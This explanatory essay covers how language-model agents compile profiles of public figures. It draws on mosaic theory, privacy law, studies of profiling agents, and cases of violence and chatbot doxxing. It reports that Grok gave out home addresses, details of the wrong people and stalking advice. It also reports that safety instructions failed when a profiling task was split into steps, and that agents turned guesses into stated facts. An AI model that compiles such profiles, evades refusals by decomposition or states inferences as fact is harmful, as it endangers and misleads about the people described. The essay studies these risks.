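# Compiling published details about public figures with language models

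## What does it mean to compile a public figure's published details, and why might it matter?

Compiling a public figure's published details means gathering facts about a well-known person from separate sources and joining them into one account. Biographers and reporters have long done this by hand. Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, now do it on request. A user types a name and a question, and within minutes the assistant searches the web and returns several paragraphs of prose, called a compiled profile. Each fact in the profile may have been public for years, yet a reader can learn something from it that none of the original pages contained, such as a politician's stake in a contract she voted for or the time of day when her house is empty.

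A public figure is a person whose office, work or fame gives the public a claim to know about part of their life. The term covers people in very different positions. Officials such as ministers, judges and legislators hold power over others, and most of them sought it. Celebrities depend on public attention for their living, but a singer's audience has much less at stake in her private dealings than voters have in a minister's. Others become known through a single controversy, such as an accountant at the centre of a fraud trial or a head teacher whose decision split a town. Public interest in them is about the dispute and tends to fade with it. The term fits people who went viral least well. A woman whose outburst on a train reached ten million phones may have no public role or press office, and may not know that strangers are looking up her street.

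Role relevance is the degree to which a fact bears on the role that made someone a public figure. A legislator's shareholdings are highly relevant in this sense, but the woman on the train has no public role for hers to bear on.

### One legislator and eight facts

Mara Lind is an invented person. She sits in a national legislature, and eight sources have each published one fact about her:

1. A gym's post shows her at its Tuesday 6:30 class.
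2. A school newsletter thanks her as a parent.
3. A property record shows a house that her family trust bought.
4. A Parkinson's charity lists her as a donor.
5. The parliamentary record shows her absences.
6. A dated photograph places her near a clinic on one of those days.
7. The company register names her husband as a director of a building firm.
8. The record of votes shows that she supported a contract which the firm won.

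None of this is secret, and most of it is dull. Gathering it in one place is called aggregation, and it makes the details easier to find even if nobody draws a conclusion from them. To find the house, a stranger would have had to know about the trust, guess which registry to search and care enough to do it. That effort protected Lind because it meant hardly anyone knew about the house, a kind of protection called practical obscurity. A profile that lists the house next to the school removes that protection, even though both facts were already public.

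Together, facts 1, 2 and 3 describe her movements by identifying her house, her child's school, and an hour each week when she is predictably elsewhere. These details are trivia to a constituent, but a stalker or burglar could plan most of a crime from them. Exposing someone's identifying or locating details against their will is called doxxing, and here a doxxer could do it without a leak or hacking.

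Facts 4, 5 and 6 point to Lind's health. When a donation to a Parkinson's charity appears beside some missed sittings and a photograph near a clinic, many readers will conclude that she has Parkinson's disease. No source states this. The reader or the model infers it from several facts, and it could easily be wrong. An assistant that writes "Lind may be ill" is still making an inference about her health from those facts. Her father may have had the disease, she may have missed the sittings for committee travel, and she may have been walking past the clinic on her way somewhere else.

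The last two facts suggest a conflict of interest, but a citizen would notice it only by reading both records, because the company register doesn't include the vote and the record of votes doesn't include the husband. The facts don't prove that Lind did anything wrong, since she may have declared the interest, or the contract may have passed without opposition. But they raise a good question about how she used her office, and voters have an obvious reason to want the answer.

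In each of these cases, the combined facts reveal, or seem to reveal, something that none of them reveals alone. This mosaic effect is hard to contain because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of facts. A set of *n* facts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Lind's eight facts make 28. A ninth fact would add eight more pairs, and eighty facts would make 3,160.

Most of those links are worthless. Only seven of the 28 pairs fall inside the three profiles, and pairing the gym class with the charity's donor list reveals little. But a few of the other 21 are harder to judge. Suppose a reporter checks the gym's post against the parliamentary record and finds that Lind missed a Tuesday vote during the class. The same post that could help a stalker would then also inform voters. It seems impossible, then, to sort the eight facts into safe and dangerous ones in advance, because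 so much depends on what each is paired with. Trying out the pairs used to be so tedious that most people didn't attempt it.

Profiles vary in how much they depend on combining sources rather than simply finding stated facts. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal information by the work needed to get it. The easiest facts to get are those a source states outright, such as an email address. Next are facts that one source implies without stating. The hardest are mosaic facts, which no single source contains and somebody has to assemble from several. In the paper's example, an anonymous student posts a conference's acceptance email with the name blacked out and calls it a "first paper". Another of the student's posts mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers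 with affiliations and the order of authors, so a searcher can combine these details to work out the student's name.

A search about a public figure starts with their name, so compiling published details adds other information, such as a routine, an illness or a motive. Lind's house belongs to the top tier and her supposed illness to the deepest. To test their scheme, Chen and colleagues built an agent, a language model that repeatedly searches, reads and decides what to do next on its own. It produced largely accurate profiles for under three dollars each.

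### Where the mosaic came from

The mosaic idea comes from espionage and is much older than language models. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering: items of little or no use by themselves can become significant in combination, because each helps explain the others. American officials made this precept into a legal argument that if an enemy can piece together a secret from harmless items, the government must be free to withhold those items.

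An early account of what separate details can reveal when combined comes from *Halkin v. Helms*, a lawsuit by 27 people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War. They wanted the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to say only whether it had collected their messages. Judge Robb (1978) rejected as naive their argument that such an answer would be harmless. He explained that a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the agency had intercepted and whose it had missed, and work out which circuits it was monitoring. Modern intelligence work, he wrote, was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger business. He drew on a 1972 ruling, *United States v. Marchetti*, in which another appeals court had observed that the significance of one item may depend on knowledge of many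 others.

The agency's watchlists had at various times held the names of about 1,200 Americans, and it had sent some 2,000 reports to other parts of government. Ironically, the mosaic argument entered the law as the agency's defence against some of the people who suspected it had compiled information about them.

In the early 1980s the argument spread through disputes over the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. One court accepted that the size of a lawyer's fee might help expose a covert operation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982) reported another ruling that let the Army keep a set of combat unit ratings secret as a compilation, even though the individual ratings were not necessarily classified. The government relied on the theory more heavily after the attacks of September 2001, according to Just Security, an online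 forum on national security law.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument, typically for withholding something. This distinction is also useful well outside spying. At the time, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* broadcast Pozen's warning that the theory was, by its very nature, especially prone to abuse. The risk arises because anyone can claim that a fact would complete the mosaic if nobody makes them show what the mosaic would reveal. A minister who wanted her husband's directorship left out of a profile could make the same claim about the directorship.

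One of these disputes closely resembled the example of Lind's supposed illness. Irwin Arieff, a journalist at *Congressional Quarterly*, asked the Navy for records of the prescription drugs it supplied to the physician who treats members of Congress. He did not ask for the patients' names. The physician, Freeman Cary, objected that people who approached his office had often "already pieced together information" about a member's condition and wanted only one more detail to confirm it. By his account, then, outsiders were compiling politicians' health profiles more than forty years ago. A trial court sided with the Navy in 1982, reasoning that the name of a drug might be the one detail someone needed to identify a member's condition. The Justice Department noted that the mosaic approach now applied to the Act's protection for personal privacy as well as to intelligence.

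In *Arieff v. U.S. Department of the Navy* (1983), Judge Scalia wrote the appeals court opinion that set the decision aside. Some 600 people could have received any given drug, so even if a drug treated only one disease, its presence on a stock list would not show who had the disease. The "mere possibility" that somebody might work it out was not enough to justify withholding the records. He also rejected the idea that the Navy could withhold them just because people would start guessing.

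Lind's health profile has the opposite weakness from Arieff's records. Those records might have pointed to a disease without showing which member of Congress had it, whereas facts 4, 5 and 6 identify Lind beyond doubt but leave her disease to guesswork. Both gaps make it unreliable to infer who has which disease. That uncertainty protected the members of Congress, but it does not protect Lind, because a profile that names her can spread a false diagnosis as easily as a true one. Scalia treated guessing as a side effect of releasing documents, but here the profile itself would contain the guess.

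AI researchers have since taken up the idea of the mosaic. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) cites Pozen's paper for the term and applies it to companies that let research agents work on confidential material. Each web search an agent sends may look harmless, but together the searches reveal the secret. Researchers have paid less attention to agents that assemble public details about a person. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) warns that such tools let users without technical skills find sensitive details, which they could not do before, and puts the share of published work on the problem at 0.2 per cent.

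### Aggregation as a harm in its own right

The mosaic argument began as a defence of government secrets. The case that combining facts can wrong the person they describe owes much to Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) set out to replace the search for one definition of privacy with a classification of the problems people call privacy problems. He sorted sixteen kinds of problem into four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives or decisions.

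Solove defines aggregation as the gathering together of information about a person and classes it as a problem of processing. He classes surveillance as a problem of collection and disclosure as a problem of dissemination, so under his scheme aggregation can do harm even when nobody has spied or leaked. A single piece of information may not reveal much, but several pieces begin to form a portrait, and analyzing them can reveal, in the words that Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes from the article, "new facts about a person that she did not expect would be known". Solove treats making a public record easier to reach as a separate problem, called increased accessibility, which corresponds to the loss of practical obscurity. A compiled profile can cause both problems at once.

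Solove was criticising an assumption he calls the secrecy paradigm, that privacy means hiding things and a fact stops being private once it has been exposed to the public in any way. Under that assumption, Lind has no grounds for complaint about any of the three profiles, because all eight facts were already public. Solove (2026) says in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that most American courts still reason this way about published information, though the Supreme Court departed from it in 1989 when it found a "vast difference" between scattered records and a computerised summary of them.

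Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, object that Solove's approach gives no principled test for what counts as a privacy problem. They also fear that labelling a real injury a privacy problem may obscure the value at stake and lead a sceptical court to dismiss it. Solove replies that very little depends on the label, and that narrow definitions have done more damage by leaving out real problems. Brookings' *Databuse* questions whether "privacy" describes the grievance well, since much of the material in a mosaic records things people did in public, such as driving through a toll booth or shopping, and most of it is "sensitive only in aggregation".

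The critics have a point about Lind's movements. When a stranger learns her Tuesday routine, she stands to lose her safety, and calling that a loss of privacy invites the reply that everyone at the gym could see her there. Solove's account can answer this reply whichever label is used. Seeing her at the gym doesn't reveal where she lives, and the harm comes from combining the two facts.

Solove's account explains how combining facts can matter even when each was already public, but it leaves open which combinations an assistant should make. Lind did not expect strangers to know her routine or discuss her health, and she may well have hoped that nobody would read the company register alongside the record of votes. All three profiles fit Solove's description of aggregation equally well, including the one a good newspaper would print on its front page. When a user asks for all the published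 details about Mara Lind, compiling them can endanger her, suggest an illness she may not have, or hold her to account for a vote. If anyone could find all eight facts, what should determine which of these profiles an assistant compiles?

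## How does a language model assemble a profile, and how good is the result?

An assistant asked about Mara Lind can draw on what its model learned in training and on what it finds by searching the web. It then has to work out which pages are about this Mara Lind, take facts from them, draw conclusions, settle contradictions and write everything up. A mistake at any step carries over into the steps after it.

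### From a name to a page of prose

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text, much of it about named people. If thousands of pages repeat a fact about someone, the model can often reproduce it without looking it up. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) measured how strongly eight models link names to 50 personal features, such as residence, eye colour and awards. It compared famous people with invented ones, about whom the models could not have learned anything. The models confidently produced several kinds of personal detail about the famous people, and association strength reliably distinguished them from the invented ones.

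When Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on everyday residents of the European Union, it reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on 11 of the 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages. Some of that is probably guesswork, because someone named Aino Virtanen very likely speaks Finnish and may well have fair hair. The researchers point out that the model also did well on less common traits, correctly giving people blue eyes although brown is the most common colour worldwide. But many Europeans have blue eyes, which makes this evidence weaker. Of the participants, 72 per cent wanted control over what models associate with their names.

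For people who are known mainly within their profession, a model's memory contributes almost nothing. Chen and colleagues asked five models about 30 computer scientists without letting them search. Four of the models got no facts right, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right less than 7 per cent of the time. For a prime minister, the model starts with a rough biography, but remembered facts come without a date or a source. A model that recalls a minister's marriage can't show where that fact came from, and the couple may have divorced since the training ended.

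Search supplies nearly everything else. An agent uses what it has just learned to choose what to look for next, so a page that mentions Lind's family trust can lead it to a property record that a search for her name would have missed. The agent that Chen and colleagues built starts from a name and an affiliation, keeps a list of its findings, looks for gaps and searches again. It also judges short previews before opening any page, which saves computation because reading whole documents uses the most.

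Some of those pages will be about somebody else. Suppose that another Mara Lind is a physiotherapist who runs marathons and once went bankrupt. If the agent mistakes her for the legislator, it will add the marathons and the bankruptcy to the legislator's profile. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) tested software that writes dossiers on scholars, and checked this step separately because choosing the wrong person's page corrupts every publication, grant and summary that follows.

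A harder version of the same problem is connecting a pseudonymous account to a real person or to another account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models extract clues to identity from what people had written, search for candidates with similar clues, and compare the most promising ones in detail. At best this found 68 per cent of the true matches, with 90 per cent of the proposed matches correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none. On a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the model identified only 9 of 125 people, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. A search that begins with a legislator's full name and office has far more information to work with. Even so, if one match in ten is wrong, an agent that links ten accounts to her will, on average, include one that belongs to someone else.

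Once the agent has the right pages, it has to extract facts from them, including some that the pages only imply. If the school newsletter thanks Lind "and the other Year 4 parents", the agent can infer her child's approximate age. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a blogger complains about waiting for a hook turn, a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, and mentions a clothing size. From these remarks, a model can infer that the blogger is a woman in Melbourne aged 45 to 50. Their agent also examined photographs, transcribing text in the background and looking for clues to the location.

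Combining facts from different pages is riskier because the same facts often fit more than one explanation. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among four agents, with roles modelled on how police profile unknown offenders. One plans, another collects a pseudonymous user's posts, a third infers personal details, and the last looks for contradictions and duplicates. In one illustration, a user keeps mentioning stand-up tours. The system first infers that the user may be a comedian or may just enjoy comedy, then concludes that the user is a comedian after reading more.

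That system gives each inference a confidence score from 1 to 5. When two of the researchers checked 1,000 inferences about Reddit users, they agreed with every one that scored above 3. This suggests that a model's confidence scores can help filter out its mistakes. But the researchers were judging from the posts and could not ask the anonymous writers, so their agreement shows only that the inferences were reasonable, not that they were true. Du and colleagues estimate that the system is more than 120 times as fast as human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost.

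Sources also contradict each other. The agent that Chen and colleagues built compares each new piece of evidence with its list, then adds, replaces or deletes a fact, generally keeping the more recent or more detailed version. This is a sensible way to update a job title but less sensible for gossip, because the latest and most detailed version may contain the most invention.

The model writes the profile last, and it can easily leave out how uncertain a claim was. An agent's notes might include "possible Parkinson's, confidence 2" next to a list of evidence. In the profile, this can become "Lind, who has supported Parkinson's research since her diagnosis", and the reader can't tell that the diagnosis began as a guess.

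### What under three dollars buys

Chen and colleagues tested their complete agent, IcebergExplorer, on 30 first authors of papers at a computer science conference, all of whom had agreed to take part. The researchers chose scholars because so much reliable information about them is online, which makes them a demanding test of how much an agent can find. The agent received only each person's name and main affiliation. The researchers checked every fact by hand, around 8,000 for a single tool. The table compares the agent with a general-purpose model and with human experts who did the same job.

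| Who compiled the profile | Average time | Facts per person | Share of facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning, no agent | 5 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |

The paper's headline result is accuracy above 90 per cent within 10 minutes for under $3, but no single run in its table achieved all of these figures. The figure of under $3 comes from the run with Gemini, which took about 21 minutes. The run with GPT-4o was accurate and fast but refused to profile 30 per cent of the people. These discrepancies matter little to the general finding, because 21 minutes of unattended computing is hardly an obstacle and newer models have since replaced all three in the table.

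The human experts found 15 facts per person, all of them correct. The agent with Gemini found 96, of which about seven were wrong, and a reader would have no easy way to tell which. The paper's formal statement of the agent's goal helps explain these errors. If *K* is the set of facts in the profile and *G* is the set of all true facts that the sources support, the goal is to make the overlap |*K* ∩ *G*| as large as possible. A false fact lies outside *G*, so including it does not lower this measure. Chen and colleagues did measure accuracy separately, but an agent that pursues the stated goal has reason to include doubtful facts that a careful biographer would usually leave out.

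Most of the details the agent found were innocuous. Accomplishments and online accounts were the largest categories, followed by careers and relationships. Its accuracy varied widely by subject. In one category, GPT-4.1 was right about a fifth of the time, while GPT-4o made no mistakes.

In a second study, 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations checked the results themselves. With GPT-4.1, the agent took about six minutes per person and found 68 facts on average, 92 per cent of which the volunteers confirmed. But only 70 per cent of the web addresses it collected as sources were correct. Three quarters of the volunteers found something that had gone online without their consent, and all of them said the information was out of their control.

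One of those volunteers had a public account about hobbies. The posts included locations, which placed the volunteer at cafés near work in one city during the week, in a different city at weekends, and regularly at expensive restaurants in both. The agent used these details to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked. This is a real example of the mosaic effect, and it closely resembles what someone could learn about Lind by combining facts 1, 2 and 3.

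Chen and colleagues also showed that such profiles are useful for persuading the people they describe. They had a model suggest jobs, products and article titles for each volunteer, based either on the agent's findings or on those of simpler methods. In blind comparisons, the volunteers preferred the suggestions based on the agent's findings 70 to 97 per cent of the time.

### Why published facts are so easy to combine

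Each of the paper's three tiers corresponds to a tool. A search engine finds stated facts, a language model can infer unstated facts from one page, and an agent is needed to assemble mosaic facts from many pages. When 60 people rated how invasive each tier felt, they gave deeper tiers higher ratings. They agreed less about the act of investigating public information, which some considered no invasion of privacy and others a severe one.

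According to Chen and colleagues, six properties of published information make the deeper tiers reachable. It persists, because archives and copies survive after someone deletes the original. It can be linked, because personal pages point to other accounts and many people reuse a nickname. Machines can read it even when it isn't text. Of 49 images the agent collected, seven still contained hidden data about their creator, camera or location. A few attributes are often enough to identify one person. Likes and follows can suggest beliefs the person never stated. The sixth property, which the paper calls composability, is the mosaic effect.

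For an ordinary person, these properties are mostly accidents of how the web works, but in Lind's case some are deliberate. A parliament keeps a permanent, searchable record of votes so that citizens can connect a vote with a name, and a company register identifies directors so that their interests are easy to trace. An agent can find Lind's house largely because of the same properties that let it find the building contract.

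### An agent against private investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared their agent with professional investigators at answering fixed, intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers. The agent used only sources that anyone can query online, and it matched the professionals at one-eighteenth of the cost. However, the professionals spent only eighteen minutes on each person, which is little time for an investigation, so they set a low standard for comparison.

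*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, compares the agent with three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators had 88 questions to answer about seven volunteers and could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours they answered 55 per cent correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it scored 78 per cent, and it answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

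Seven people is a small sample, and the rules put the investigators at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use offline sources. The result is therefore weak evidence about who would do better in a full investigation. It is stronger evidence about desk research, because the investigators were free to use AI themselves and the agent still did as well for a fraction of the money.

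The researchers also produced long profiles, which they call dossiers, of about 140 volunteers. Antipov reports that the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. The 89 people who read theirs in full rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80 per cent found at least one item they thought extremely hard to discover, and 27 per cent rated the potential harm from disclosure as high. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. At the investigators' rates, that would cost $2,160, so the saving on a full dossier was similar in scale to the saving in the contest, although this figure relies on guesses by people who were mostly not investigators.

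Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred facts that three volunteers had not published, because they or others who knew them had published enough for a patient reader to do the same. In one dossier, the agent set out the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped, and the volunteer admitted that this revealed an infidelity "I thought was well hidden". The agent worked out another volunteer's home address from an abbreviation in the family's email domain. It also connected a third volunteer with her father, which she had not expected because neither of them had ever mentioned the relationship publicly.

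The "sources that anyone can query" included commercial databases as well as social media, registers and websites, and Antipov notes that some of these databases search data from past leaks. An address stolen from a shop's customer list may be available to anyone willing to pay for it, but neither the shop nor the customer chose to publish it. The agent therefore did more than compile published details, and an assistant limited to pages that their owners chose to make public would presumably find less.

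Ninety-seven per cent of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers. When the researchers examined 20 people's dossiers closely, they found that about 3 per cent of the statements were false, and they could not settle another 2 per cent. Even a low error rate can put a mistake in almost every dossier when the dossiers are long. If each statement had an independent 3 per cent chance of being false, a text with about 115 statements would have a 97 per cent chance of containing an error, and a 12,800-word dossier can contain many more statements than that.

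The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused somebody of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Of the false statements that the study assessed, 13 per cent could have caused significant harm, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an account of the research by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Accurate details also make a false statement among them more credible, so someone who has read forty pages of accurate detail about a person is unlikely to doubt one sentence about an inflated CV.

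### What happened when people tried to stop it

The most obvious safeguard is to tell the model to refuse. Chen and colleagues added a standing instruction to reject privacy-related tasks and tested it with four models at each of four stages of their agent's work. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. The exception was GPT-4o, which refused about 7 per cent of the time when asked to reason about what the collected facts meant.

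The reason seems to be that no single stage looks like profiling. Judging whether a snippet is relevant or updating a list of facts is routine office work, and the model doing it is given only that part of the task. In the same study, Gemini's deep research service, which runs long searches for its users, refused every request to profile one of the scholars. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only one in 30 when the researchers used it inside their agent. A model can apparently recognise an intrusive request when it is given the whole request, but a safeguard that checks one step at a time will miss harm that arises only when the steps are combined.

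The subjects didn't have much success in defending themselves either. Chen and colleagues placed text on personal pages to distract the agent or feed it false data, but this almost never worked, with a best result of 0.23 per cent. According to 爱范儿, one volunteer in the study by Paleka and colleagues planted false details across the web, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a wrong birth year and home town, and slightly altered internship dates. The agent cross-checked its sources and concluded that the volunteer was using deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the detail about the girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent use 5 per cent more of its budget.

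This case involved only one person and a few lies, so a more determined effort might work better. For a public figure, though, the tactic would be objectionable even if it worked, because a minister who invents a home town is misleading voters.

Changes at the source look more promising. Chen and colleagues recommend that publishers remove hidden data from files, stop linking people's accounts automatically, and use initials in announcements that don't need a full name. They did not test these measures, but they helped several volunteers request the deletion of particular pages, and some publishers removed both the originals and later copies. Lind might persuade the gym to take down its post with a similar request, but she could not expect the parliament to remove her votes.

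爱范儿 reports that, among volunteers who had read their own dossiers, 42 per cent thought an AI assistant should usually refuse to profile a person and 14 per cent thought it should usually help, which leaves 44 per cent who took neither position. These volunteers understood what they were judging better than most survey respondents do. But the technology had just been used on them, and someone who wants an assistant to refuse questions about his own love life may still want it to answer questions about his senator's shareholdings. The researchers' recommendation is narrower. They want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority form of misuse, and to test for it before releasing a model.

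### What changes when the subject is famous

The people in these studies were scholars and volunteers, and few if any were public figures. The main exception is Du and colleagues' set of 220 Twitter accounts, which included verified figures because their details were easier to check. Applying the results to ministers and film stars therefore takes some care.

The low cost applies to public figures too, but it matters most for the less prominent ones. Newspapers and political opponents could always afford to investigate a head of government, but seldom everyone in a legislature. At $100 each, dossiers on 600 legislators would cost $60,000, whereas 30 hours of an investigator's time on each would cost about $1.3 million. An agent like the one that Chen and colleagues built could produce its shorter profiles of all 600 for under $1,800. Agents therefore remove the practical obscurity of people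 like backbenchers, district judges and the accountant from the fraud trial.

Agents should also find more about famous people, since there is more to find. Chen and colleagues regard their results as close to an upper limit because scholars are so visible online, but a well-known politician leaves a larger trail than almost any scholar. Official records and serious journalism make much of that trail unusually reliable, but it also includes parody accounts, fan fiction, campaign attacks and decades of gossip, which few scholars face. Compared with profiles of scholars, profiles of politicians therefore seem likely to be more accurate about votes and offices and less accurate about marriages and illnesses, though this is speculative.

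Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. If one gossip site reports that Lind is ill and thirty others copy it, an agent that counts sources will find thirty-one in agreement, although only one of them had any evidence. If the rumour was also in the model's training text, the search will appear to confirm what the model learned in training. This is less of a problem for private people, because hardly anybody repeats rumours about them.

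The volunteers also had an advantage over public figures because they read their profiles and could correct them. When a user asks an assistant about Lind, Lind never sees the answer, and the next user may get a different one.

### How likely is it that Lind is ill?

The inference about Lind's health shows how a profile can mislead even when every fact in it is true. Suppose that, before we consider any clues, the chance that Lind has Parkinson's disease is 1 in 200, the rate among people like her. The profile's three clues are the donation to a Parkinson's charity, the missed sittings and the photograph near a clinic.

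The strength of a clue depends on how much more common it is among people who have the disease than among people who don't. This number is called a likelihood ratio. Let it be 4 for the donation, 3 for the absences and 5 for the photograph. These values are invented, but they are fairly generous, since plenty of healthy people give to charities and walk past clinics. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by all three ratios:

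(0.005 / 0.995) × 4 × 3 × 5 ≈ 0.30

Odds of 0.30 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23 per cent. Lind probably doesn't have the disease, even though the three clues together have made it about 46 times more likely.

Among 10,000 people like her, 50 would have the disease and 9,950 would not. If all three clues turned up for 30 per cent of the ill people and 0.5 per cent of the healthy ones, which gives the same combined ratio of 60, then 15 ill people and about 50 healthy ones would have all three. An assistant that announced a diagnosis for everyone in that group would be wrong about more than three quarters of them.

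Even 23 per cent is probably too high, because the clues are not independent. The photograph was taken on one of the days when Lind missed a sitting, and anyone who spends the day near a clinic, for whatever reason, will be absent from parliament. If the absences add nothing once the photograph is known, the combined ratio falls from 60 to 20 and the probability to about 9 per cent. The photograph is also weaker evidence if the agent was looking for signs of illness, because it would have kept the one picture near a clinic and passed over hundreds taken elsewhere. The thirty copied rumours would add nothing, since a rumour is just as likely to be copied whether it is true or false.

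The clues would need a combined ratio above 199 to make the disease more likely than not. A statement from Lind herself would easily be enough, but more clues of the same kind might not be, especially if they shared another explanation, such as that she drives her father, who has Parkinson's, to his appointments.

An overall accuracy of 93 or 97 per cent offers little reassurance here, because such averages come mostly from facts like employers and publications, which an agent can copy from a page. Even if Lind's profile listed her votes, her husband's directorship and her charity donation correctly, checking those facts would not show whether she is ill.

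## What has happened when well-known people's details were put together?

In the worst cases on record, attackers gathered officials' details themselves and then went to the officials' homes. In newer cases involving language models, a chatbot gave out an address or a legal name, or made a false accusation. The documented consequences of these newer cases are less severe.

### Attacks at home

On 19 July 2020, Roy Den Hollander, a lawyer who had brought a case before the federal judge Esther Salas, went to her home in New Jersey dressed as a delivery driver. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, wounded her husband, and later shot himself. Salas said two weeks afterwards that Den Hollander had "a complete dossier" on her family, including where they lived and which church they attended. Investigators also found his folder on Sonia Sotomayor, a Supreme Court justice. New Jersey and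 Congress later passed laws named after Daniel.

A stranger who knew which church Salas attended could work out where to find her at a regular hour, just as one who knew Lind's gym class could find Lind. But Den Hollander went to Salas's house, which required only her address. The dossier shows how thoroughly he prepared, though most of its contents may have made no difference to the attack.

On 14 June 2025, a man disguised as a police officer went to the homes of four Minnesota legislators. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former Speaker of the state's House of Representatives, and her husband Mark, and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette. Prosecutors charged Vance Boelter. An FBI affidavit describes notebooks in his car that named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's address beside her name. One notebook also listed 11 people-search sites, which combine public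 records with commercial data to provide people's addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names.

The affidavit didn't show that any of these sites supplied Hortman's address. The New York Times reported that her campaign website listed it and that Hoffman's was on his official page. People-search sites would have been more useful for finding officials who had not published their own addresses.

Den Hollander's attack came two years before ChatGPT existed, and the evidence made public in the Minnesota case pointed to notebooks and people-search sites. These cases show how dangerous a compiled list can be, but they are not evidence that language models have made such attacks more common.

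A more recent attack is harder to interpret. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at one of two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belonged to the head of OpenAI, setting fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested him at the company's headquarters less than an hour and a half later. He was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of apparent board members, chief executives and investors in the AI industry, according to FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, the Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026).

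The affidavit doesn't explain how he found the addresses and doesn't mention a language model. This omission is weak evidence that he didn't use one, because Villalobos notes that she included only what she needed to justify an arrest.

If an assistant had helped in any of these attacks, it would probably have mainly saved the attacker time, especially with a list of 45 names. Someone who spends weeks planning a murder can also spend an afternoon finding an address. The time saved may matter more for someone who acts in anger and would otherwise have given up by the next day, although none of these cases tests this.

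### Chatbots that gave out addresses

People can summon Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into public conversations on the social network X. In November 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photograph of his vandalised front lawn. The picture contained no address. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address* that another user admired the mailbox and asked Grok where it was, and Grok named Portnoy and gave a full street address. Grok's post drew more than 1.3 million views and was still up when Wilkins wrote the article.

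Wilkins compared the address with street-level photographs online and found what looked like the same yard, though he said it might be the wrong house. It isn't known how Grok found the address. It may have matched something in the picture, but Portnoy's name was also on the post, and the *Wall Street Journal* had already written about his purchase of a mansion. The vandals evidently knew where he lived before Grok gave the address, but Grok's answer revealed it to more people, including many who had never thought of looking.

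The following week, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* on a test of Grok with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Most requests contained little more than a name and the word "address". Ten answers gave a correct current home address, seven gave an old one, and four gave a correct workplace. Grok often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses. It refused outright only once, while ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparable requests.

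In a dozen cases, Grok gave the journalists details of the wrong person, often in a list of people with similar names. A stalker looking for a public figure with a common name could therefore end up at a stranger's home. xAI did not respond to the findings.

Harrison Dupré suggests that Grok was searching databases of scraped personal records and checking them against social media, workplace sites and school records. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) likewise treats the problem as chatbots passing on what data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, already hold. The people-search sites in the Minnesota notebook are part of the same trade. Someone using those sites has to choose among them and sort through several people with the same name, whereas Grok attempted all of this from a two- or three-word request.

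Grok also gave detailed instructions for stalking and surveillance, according to *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best friend* (Cluley, 2025). The chatbot was answering journalists, so its answers show what it would do for a stalker but not whether it has helped a real one.

### Legal names, illnesses and private lives

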